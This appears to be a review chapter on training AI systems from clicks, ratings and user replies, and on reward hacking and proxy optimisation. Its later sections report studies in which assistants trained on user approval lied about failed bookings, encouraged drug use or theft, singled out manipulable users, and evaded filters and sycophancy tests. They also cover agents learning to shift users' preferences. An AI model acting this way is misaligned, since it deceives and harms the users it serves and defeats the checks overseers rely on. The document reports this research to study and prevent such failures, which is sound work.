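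Clicks are more useful for comparing results that the same person saw. Before clicking on the third result, students had looked at the second in 83 per cent of cases and the first in 74 per cent, but at the fifth in only 22 per cent. A click on the third result is therefore evidence that it looked better than the two above it, but almost no evidence about the fifth. The evidence is stronger because the student chose the third result despite trust bias. Joachims and colleagues used several rules to extract preferences from clicks, compared these preferences with the judges' opinions, and found them "reasonably accurate on average". But comparing a clicked result with skipped results above it always favours the lower one, so an agent that learned only from these comparisons would never get evidence for keeping its current ranking.

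*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the same experiments, extended the comparisons to successive searches. The students entered about two queries per question and clicked on fewer than one result per query, so many lists received no clicks. If someone ignores the results for "Michael Jordan", then searches for "Michael Jordan statistician" and opens a page, she presumably prefers that page to the ones she passed over. Such comparisons also agreed reasonably well with the judges.

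The researchers had set the questions, and each had a right answer, so a judge could work out what the searcher needed. A judge would find it much harder to say which of ten recommended videos a stranger ought to prefer.

### Reading time

Goecks and Shavlik designed their browsing agent on the assumption that people stay on pages that interest them and scroll through them. The evidence for this is mixed. Joachims and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which reading time indicated interest in news stories, and one from 2001 in which reading time and scrolling predicted the relevance of web pages. Kelly and Belkin (2004) found that display time, or how long a document stays on the screen, did not indicate relevance when people were searching for information, because it varied too much between people and between tasks.

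How long someone spends on a page depends partly on their task. Someone checking the time of a train may leave a useful page after five seconds, while someone comparing pension plans may spend three minutes finding out that a page is useless. If a designer counts every visit longer than thirty seconds as a success, the agent will get both cases wrong. This is less of a problem for an agent that learns from one person doing one kind of task, as Goecks and Shavlik's agent did in its test.

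Reading time may still help when combined with other signals. Joachims and colleagues report that Fox and colleagues (2005) could predict the relevance of a single search result well from several measures, including reading time and how the user left the page.

### One post in ten positions

Position also matters in feeds, where nobody has typed a query. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, each containing ten posts. Participants had two minutes to select one to three posts they would like to read more about. They then rated six of the ten for personal relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading. Each participant did this for three sets of posts. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different positions.

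In Chan and colleagues' study, participants selected the top post about 36 per cent of the time and the bottom one about 24 per cent. Being at the top of the feed rather than in the lower half raised a post's odds of selection (the chance of selecting it divided by the chance of not selecting it) by about two thirds, whereas a participant's interest in the topic raised them by only about 40 per cent. Position had no significant effect on any of the three ratings. Only 27 of the 585 participants said that position had influenced their choices, so asking people why they clicked would probably not have revealed the effect.

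These participants picked posts from a still image and had to pick at least one, so the size of the effect may differ in a live feed. But the experiment shows how a ranking can produce clicks that appear to confirm it. An agent that puts a post ninth will record fewer clicks on it than if it had put the post at the top, and if it ignores the effect of position, it will conclude that the post belonged near the bottom. Chan and colleagues suggest occasionally shuffling the top posts, which might yield signals that depend less on position.

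### Correcting for what people saw

Designers can also correct the clicks they already have. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, weight each click according to the chance that the user saw the item. As *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains, the method assumes that a user clicks on a result if she sees it and judges it relevant:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(judged relevant once seen)

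Dividing the click rate by the chance of being seen gives an estimate of relevance. Suppose a service displays two items 100 times each.

| Item | Clicks per 100 displays | Chance that a user sees it | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of the list | 20 | 100% | 20 / 100 = 0.2 |
| Further down | 10 | 25% | 10 / 25 = 0.4 |

The lower item received 10 clicks, half as many as the higher one, but only about 25 of the 100 people saw it. The correction counts each of those clicks four times to estimate the total if everyone had seen the item. This gives the lower item 40 clicks to the higher item's 20, making it the better one.

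The extra weight multiplies chance variation along with the clicks. With 100 displays, the typical sampling error is about 0.04 for the top item and 0.12 for the lower one, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 displays at the same rates, the difference would be fairly reliable. The method cannot help an item that nobody sees, because there are no clicks to reweight.

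The estimate also depends on knowing how likely people are to see the item. If the true figure for the lower item were 50 per cent instead of 25, its estimated relevance would fall to 0.2 and the two items would tie. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel report that their method is robust to errors in the visibility model and to noisy clicks.

Trust bias is a separate difficulty. Suppose everybody sees the top two results and they are equally relevant, but twice as many people click on the first because the search engine put it there. After dividing clicks by visibility, the first result still appears twice as relevant. A service can deal with this by showing the same items in different positions at random, as Chan and colleagues did, and measuring the whole effect of position, whether from attention or trust. It must then assume that position changes the clicks on every item in the same proportion.

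### Copied answers

An assistant usually gives one answer at a time, so position matters less, but users still differ in how readily they leave a trace of their approval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply similar reasoning to actions such as copying or liking an answer. In their model, a user copies an answer if she likes it and is also inclined to act:

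P(copy) = P(she likes the answer) × P(she acts)

People often copy facts they need for a document but rarely copy a line from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Request | P(likes) | P(acts) | Copies per 100 answers | Chance that she liked an answer she didn't copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.43 |
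| Casual conversation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.59 |

Users like casual replies as often as other answers but copy them less often, so a developer who treated every uncopied answer as a failure would train the assistant to avoid casual conversation. Wang and colleagues instead train one network to estimate the chance that a user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance that she acts. They use these estimates to calculate the probability that she liked each uncopied answer, retrain the networks on the results and repeat the process.

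The researchers tested the method on three public collections of answers that people or AI models had already rated. They hid the ratings, simulated which answers users would copy, and measured how well each reward model recovered the hidden ratings. On a collection about safety, their model explained 79 per cent of the variation in the hidden ratings, compared with 55 per cent for a model that treated uncopied answers as bad. On a collection about helpfulness, the figures were 31 and 12 per cent. The advantage was largest when users rarely copied answers they liked.

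Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but data on copying alone cannot confirm that they are. A copy rate of 0.3 could mean that users like 60 per cent of the answers and copy half of those, or that they like half the answers and copy 60 per cent of those. The noisy-rational model has the same problem, because choices in it depend only on the product of reliability and strength of preference. Search engines can measure the effect of position by moving results around, but to learn how often satisfied users copy, a developer would probably have to ask some users whether they were satisfied.

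The method also assumes that users never copy an answer they dislike. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception, and a user might also copy a wrong answer to show it to a colleague. Their simulated users always followed the assumption, so the experiments could not measure how much such exceptions matter.

### People who try to train their recommender

All these corrections treat a click as a response to the item. Shirali's model of a worker who turns down songs she would have enjoyed suggests that a click can also be a response to the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether real people behave this way. They recruited 750 people online to use a music player they had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657. Participants could like, dislike, skip or restart songs during two five-minute sessions. The player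 chose songs at random, so nothing a participant did could affect which song came next.

The experimental conditions differed only in their instructions. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no such information.

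Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. Expecting recommendations also led people to press like or dislike 3.6 more times, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these participants were sorting quickly through the music to give the algorithm more information. A service that used listening time as a measure of enjoyment would have estimated that they liked the songs less.

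Participants may simply have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than the uninformed group did, although their instructions never mentioned those buttons. They add that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing.

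If people press "like" to shape their recommendations, as the researchers propose, a hint that likes matter should have more effect on those who expect recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this, and suggest that participants already believed from experience that likes matter most. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people's behaviour depends on what they believe about a system than evidence of why they behave that way.

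Participants' accounts of their own habits help to fill this gap. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they disliked in the study, to get more punk music. Others said they withhold likes from songs they enjoy to avoid hearing too many similar ones, or use private browsing to keep a passing curiosity from affecting their recommendations. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify these accounts in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent of participants as clearly trying to influence their recommendations in everyday life, 28 per cent as not trying to, and the rest as unclear. The proportions varied widely between sessions, so they are only a rough guide.

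These habits make it harder to compare two algorithms. Suppose a music service tries a new recommender in an A/B test and the number of likes rises. Listeners may be enjoying the music more, or they may be using likes more often to correct a recommender that keeps getting their taste wrong.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of assistant users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They looked for a substitute for this feedback in how people read. Their data come from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked AI models questions. In 695 cases, a worker compared two models' answers side by side and said which was better. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times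 a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

Models trained only on the text of the questions and answers predicted the workers' preferences correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding measurements of mouse movement and gaze, such as how far down each answer the worker had read, raised accuracy to 64 per cent. The 64 per cent figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all 695 comparisons, including comparisons on which they later tested the model. Without that selection, accuracy was 61 per cent.

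The mouse proved more useful than the webcam. Workers had to scroll through long answers, so the pointer tended to follow their eyes, and those who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it. This is a form of reading time, but it largely avoids Kelly and Belkin's objection because each comparison involves one person reading two answers to the same question. It may work less well for ordinary users, who usually see one answer and are not reading to judge it, whereas these workers knew they would have to state a preference.

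Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small language models, and another AI model scored the answers on a ten-point scale. Training on preferences predicted from the text and mouse data improved scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for preferences predicted from the text alone and only 0.11 for the workers' own stated preferences. Mouse data cannot indicate the workers' stated preferences better than the statements themselves, so the larger gain must have another source. Chang and colleagues attribute it to the training method, which gives more weight to confident predictions, whereas the stated preferences came without a measure of confidence.

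The AI judge may also have been unreliable. In a check on 30 prompts, it gave two trained models the same average improvement of 0.47. Human judges rated the model trained on text-based predictions as having worsened by 0.41 points and the one trained on mouse and gaze data as having improved by 0.38.

### What a user's reply can teach an assistant

A user who is unhappy with an answer often says so in her next message. This implicit feedback can contain far more information than a click. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such replies in two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. Training a model on the content of complaints, rather than only on the fact that users complained, improved its performance on MTBench, which has short questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They concluded that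 replies are useful for understanding users but are a noisy signal for training.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies in how researchers measure improvement. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code, and had a model insert four kinds of error into good answers. One altered answer told the user to delete every account from a database instead of only the inactive ones. The same model also wrote replies that a dissatisfied user might send. It and a smaller model then revised the answers, with or without seeing a reply. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

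| Reply to the faulty answer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Identifies the problem | 93% | 66% |
| Explains how to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Even a bare complaint, which provides about as much information as a thumbs-down, helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations. With the complaint, the larger model resolved the issue 89 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent without it, and the smaller model 53 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent.

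They then showed an AI judge pairs of revisions and let it choose one or declare a tie. They selected pairs in which only the revision made with the reply had fixed the problem, so a competent judge should always have preferred it. For the larger model, the judge did so in 55 per cent of cases with inserted errors and 34 per cent of cases with real complaints. It tended to favour improvements in style and miss corrections of substance. Liu and colleagues had used a reward model to compare answers written with and without feedback, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues believe a similar bias hid the benefit of feedback.

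When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions, it was right 88 per cent of the time on errors it could fix without help, but only 72 per cent on errors it had needed a reply to fix. The judge may make mistakes because user replies contain information that the models lack, which would make the replies valuable for training but also make their value hard for another model to recognise.

The case is convincing for the inserted errors, where the fault is known and human checkers largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed it. Their agreement was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For real conversations it was only 0.24. The automatic test for those conversations also measured whether the revision did what the user had requested, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the request.

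Liu and colleagues studied whether users' replies could improve a model's answers to other people's questions, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model repair the answer that a user had complained about. Don-Yehiya's group expects the benefit to carry over to training but has not shown that it does.

Complaints may not carry over easily to other users, because many reflect one person's wishes. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove such cases, and it discarded slightly more than half of the real complaints. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a single message can contain several kinds of request. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from cooking and then request an unrelated poem. They separate these parts and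 train the model to apply the correction by default, offer the analogy only where it suits the task, and learn nothing from the poem request. A system that treated the whole message as one complaint might start putting cooking analogies in everyone's answers.

### Ratings that reward agreement

Explicit feedback avoids some of these problems, because a person who rates an answer is at least trying to judge it. But people can like an answer that serves them badly. This can happen with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for this fault in 2025. Later that year, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reported how people responded to sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice about conflicts with others.

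In two experiments, participants who used the sycophantic model rated its responses higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict. A developer who collected quality ratings, trust ratings and return visits would probably find that all three favoured the sycophantic model. Combining these measures would not reveal the problem, because the same flattery raises them all.

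Some people are right to stand their ground, so being less willing to make peace is not always a bad outcome. The content of the advice is more concerning. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and they suggest that this may be why users became less willing to repair the conflict. Users are unlikely to rate the advice lower for this omission, because someone who has read only a flattering account of a quarrel may not notice what is missing.

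## Training experiments in which the true objective is known

When researchers use a judge's opinion or a survey answer to check a click, both can be wrong in the same way. Training experiments avoid this problem because researchers define the true objective themselves, as a formula or a program. They then train an agent on a different signal and score it on both that signal and the true objective.

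A company's logs contain only proxies and cover only the products it was willing to release. An experimenter can train dozens of agents, vary one thing at a time, continue well past the point where a company would stop, and see the true score throughout. But the target is only as realistic as the experimenter makes it. These experiments measure how far an agent trained on one score falls short on another, but not how far the "true" score differs from what real people want.

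### Faulty rewards and more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of this kind, using agents that are tiny by present standards. The agents drove cars on a simulated highway, set restrictions during a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic, and played the Atari game *River Raid*. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used the wrong concept, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, depending on the task.

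| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type of fault | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Counts average speed, not commuting time | Wrong concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Too narrow a scope | Yes, suddenly |
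| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | Wrong weights | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong concept | Yes, suddenly |
| *River Raid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weights | No |
| *River Raid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk, not cost | Wrong concept | Yes |

The true reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and for three of the four with a wrong concept. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about what a proxy measures than about its exact weights.

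The traffic task shows how a sudden fall happens. In an example with invented numbers, twenty cars are driving along three kilometres of highway and the agent's car is waiting on a ramp. If the agent's car merges, the twenty slow from 30 to 25 metres per second and the agent's car averages 20, so the mean speed is 24.8. If it stays on the ramp, the mean speed is 28.6. The mean commute is about two minutes if it merges, but nearly four and a half minutes if it is still on the ramp an hour later. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, but it can lengthen the average commute without limit. In the experiment, smaller networks learned to merge and larger ones learned to stop, so engineers who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning.

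Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs for each agent. The two were usually well correlated, even in tasks where the true reward later fell, so checking the correlation would often have given false reassurance. It was still somewhat informative, because the most closely correlated pairs did not fail and the negatively correlated pairs failed worst.

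With the *River Raid* proxy that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but during longer training the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then declined. A proxy that remains reliable under one kind of improvement in the agent may therefore fail under another.

In the insulin task, whether larger networks did worse depends on which objective the experimenter treats as the true one. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin they used, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than the emergency visits they prevented, at $1,350 each. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they made cost the true reward, taking the viewpoint of a poorer patient. A doctor might well have chosen risk as the true objective and considered cost the faulty proxy.

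The researchers also tried to detect such failures without seeing the true reward. Their detectors compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. On a scale where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect, each detector scored above 85 per cent on at least one of five tasks and below 60 per cent on at least one other.

### A large model in place of the human

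Developers would need an enormous number of new human judgements to track how the real quality of an assistant's answers changes as they optimise those answers against a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model's score and treated the large model's score as the answers' true quality.

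They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score followed two simple formulas:

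best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how steeply the true score climbs, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The curve below is for best-of-n sampling, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
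| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. Here the peak is at d = 2, with a score of 1. A developer who used the reward model to pick the best of 60,000 answers would get a third less benefit than from picking the best of 150, even though the reward model's score would keep rising. The reinforcement learning curve peaks later, at d = exp(α/β − 1).

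Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance. Adding a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their training settings.

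The formula also suggests that collecting fresh judgements during training would help. On the reinforcement learning curve with the same α and β, moving a distance of 4 against one fixed reward model yields a true score of 2.6. If developers retrain the reward model after each unit of distance, and every stage follows the same curve, the four stages yield 1 each, or 4 in total. The researchers derived this prediction but did not test it.

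One example from Gao and colleagues shows the limits of using a large model in place of a human. The question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which is correct and which the large model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which the large model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the large model scored at 0.55. The large model, whose scores the experiment treats as the truth, therefore scored a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the difference between the two models but misses the difference between a judge's choices and what people intend.

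### What later work has changed

Some newer methods train an assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a true score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent performance from declining by this measure, and may have made the decline worse.

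The OpenAI study found that more comparisons helped, but found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, which repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score attainable with a reward model rose in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for M.

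√log M grows extremely slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the task as picking the best item from a list of random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, and comparisons reveal nothing about answers they don't cover. If p is the share of all answers that suit a particular prompt, K is the limit on KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of true quality, then

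gain in true score ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

When K is the smaller, the ceiling rises with √KL, matching the initial rise that the OpenAI study found. When the data are the limit, extra optimisation cannot help. For example, with 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a hundred suitable, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 does not raise the ceiling. In practice, the allowed KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

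The close fit is a little surprising, because the theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of a similar one, which is plainly untrue of real text. The theory also explains the ceiling better than the fall, because its guarantee concerns a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the expected true score. For the smallest reward model, the data did not clearly distinguish √log M from log M. The trend still held when noise changed a third of the judge's choices.

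Other researchers have tried to reduce the fall by combining several reward models or by lowering the scores of answers that a reward model has little basis for judging. Aouad and colleagues cite such work from 2023 to 2025, including a paper on ensembles of reward models, which, according to its title, "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### A recommender without the right categories

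More data will not help an agent if the data lack the distinction that matters to the user. *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random* (Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin, 2022) describes a simulated service that sorts films into 100 categories, shows 20 at a time and counts each click as a sign of liking. When simulated users clicked on what they liked, the service scored an average of 14.95 out of a possible 15 over 1,000 rounds.

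The researchers then gave a user a taste that the categories didn't capture. She likes films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, but the service knows only labels such as drama and comedy. At the start, she would like half the films in every category. When she clicks on a drama, the service shows her more dramas, even though there is now one fewer left that she would like. It therefore keeps favouring the categories where it is using up the films she likes. The service did slightly worse than one that chose categories at random, and it still did no better than random when the researchers had it restock every film it had shown.

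This result is partly due to the setup. Every category began with the same share of films she liked, so even a perfect estimate for each category would have been useless. If Spanish films had been more common among the dramas, the service would have learned something.

A second simulation kept the right categories but changed what a click meant. This user likes only category 90 and doesn't know its name, so she opens films in order until she finds one she likes. She always clicks the categories listed ahead of 90, so they have perfect success rates. The service breaks ties in favour of lower category numbers, so twenty categories she dislikes eventually fill the list. She opens all twenty films and enjoys none, but the service counts every one as a success. A random list would have included category 90 a fifth of the time.

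How severe this failure is depends on how the service orders tied categories. If it ordered them at random, the category she likes could appear in the list and stay there. In a milder version, the user likes films from four categories to varying degrees, and the service satisfies her 88 per cent of the time. Zobel and colleagues say that random choice would do better here too, but by their figures a random list would satisfy her only about 48 per cent of the time.

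More generally, they argue that the service could not have detected the problem from its own measurements, because its log looked better for the dissatisfied user than for anyone else. A designer could have discovered the failure quickly by asking a few users whether they had found anything to watch, but would first have needed a reason to ask.

### Agents that change the people who score them

In all these experiments the target stays fixed while the agent learns, but people change, partly because of what they see online. A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads an agent to do the latter.

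The usual safeguard is to make the agent short-sighted, giving it credit only for the present click so that it gains nothing by changing what someone will want tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of this. In each round, an agent may make an investment that lowers its present reward by half a point and adds a full point to its next one. The investment stands for changing the users. An agent that maximises only its present reward should never invest, and agents given ordinary training almost never did.

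The result changed when the researchers kept the stated objective the same but added population-based training, a common technique for tuning the learning process. It trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. An agent that always invests averages 0 per round and one that never invests averages −0.5, so the copying favours investors even though no single agent is looking ahead. With large populations, agents often learned to invest.

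Rotating agents among several copies of the environment largely prevented this, because each agent's investment then benefited the next one to arrive. The researchers also tried both training methods on a simulated news service, where reading about a topic increased a user's interest in it and users who disliked the top story came back less often. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. Typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Rotating agents did not work well in this simulation.

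Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how strongly real news services change their readers. But it does show that a seemingly purely technical choice can determine whether an agent exploits such influence. The extra change appeared only with agents whose predictions were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a test on weaker agents would have missed it.

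One response is to estimate a recommender's influence on users' preferences before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the past choices of simulated users to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement pushed users with varied tastes towards the same preferences. One that maximised only short-term engagement did so to a lesser degree. Optimising for the short term therefore removes an incentive to change users' preferences, but the preferences can still change.

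To decide how much change is too much, the researchers compared users' preferences with the preferences those users would have developed under a recommender that chose at random. Suppose a viewer now values videos of car crashes at 9 but would have valued them at 3 if the service had shown her random videos. The difference of 6 counts against the recommender. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than one penalised for such differences during training. The penalised recommender still attracted engagement.

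The method has to assume a rule that connects preferences to choices, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. It also treats the random recommender's effect on people as harmless. A service that introduced someone to a kind of music she came to love would receive the same penalty as one that got her hooked on car crashes. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation and present the measure as a way to flag changes for inspection.

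### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

An assistant that talks to people has more ways to influence its score than a recommender does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The same model also simulated the users, except in one task where GPT-4o-mini supplied their ratings. Before this training, the model had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations the researchers set up.

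In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded or asked whether the user still wanted to travel given the weather. In another task, users said they were tempted to take drugs or steal and rewarded the assistant for approving, so it learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

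Most people would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

A small minority of users can affect what an assistant learns even when approval is averaged over all users. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of good advice and disapprove of bad advice, and the other two do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 approvals and 2 disapprovals, a net score of 96. Giving everyone bad advice scores −96. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart scores 100 by giving each group the advice it approves of. Personalisation, which developers want for good reasons, makes this last strategy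 possible.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration, and an assistant that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as the original model. Those tests contain few conversations with the kind of user the assistant had learned to exploit.

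The researchers deliberately made some users gameable, and at first described them to the assistant as gullible or dependent. The assistant still learned to target them when the descriptions omitted these traits. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. No real people took part, because repeatedly releasing a harmful assistant to vulnerable users would be unethical. The experiment therefore does not show what share of real users would reward such behaviour, but Williams and colleagues argue that a very small share would be enough for an assistant to learn it.

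### Which preferences should count

An assistant is harder to judge when the person changes her mind and is afterwards glad of it than when it encourages someone to steal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them, and showing them is worth −100 to him. Seeing them makes him a believer, and each further showing is then worth +100. If the recommender stops, he returns to his earlier views. The table gives totals over five rounds, counting a round without conspiracy theories as 0.

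| Whose preferences judge each round | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's before he saw any | −500 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | 300 | 0 |
| Bob's as a believer | 500 | 0 |

A recommender that adds up clicks over time uses the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants when he clicks. This creates an incentive to convert Bob, since the initial loss of 100 is recovered in the next round. The incentive exists even if nobody at the company decides that believers' preferences count for more.

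Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it would fail other people. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns its user Charlie's preferences at their first meeting, when he endorses an unhealthy way of thinking. If the chatbot holds to those preferences, it will keep encouraging that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Similarly, if Bob had already been a believer when the recommender first learned his preferences, it would have kept him a believer.

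A designer also cannot tell from the numbers which kind of case they are facing. The table that describes the conspiracy theories could equally describe piano lessons that a child resents at first and later loves, which many parents would approve of. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may depend on facts that the mathematical description leaves out, such as whether the influence was legitimate. This is another reason a designer needs a normative assumption, and it holds even if the agent knows exactly what the person wants at every moment.

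The paper compares eight possible standards. Each either gives an agent reasons to influence people in objectionable ways or is so cautious that the agent may do nothing in many situations. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes will change, even without a theory of whose wishes count. But a friend can usually explain her advice, and the person she advised can object. A recommender that learns from clicks would record Bob's objection only if he stopped clicking, and by then he may no longer want to object.

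## Audits of live systems against a second measure of the target

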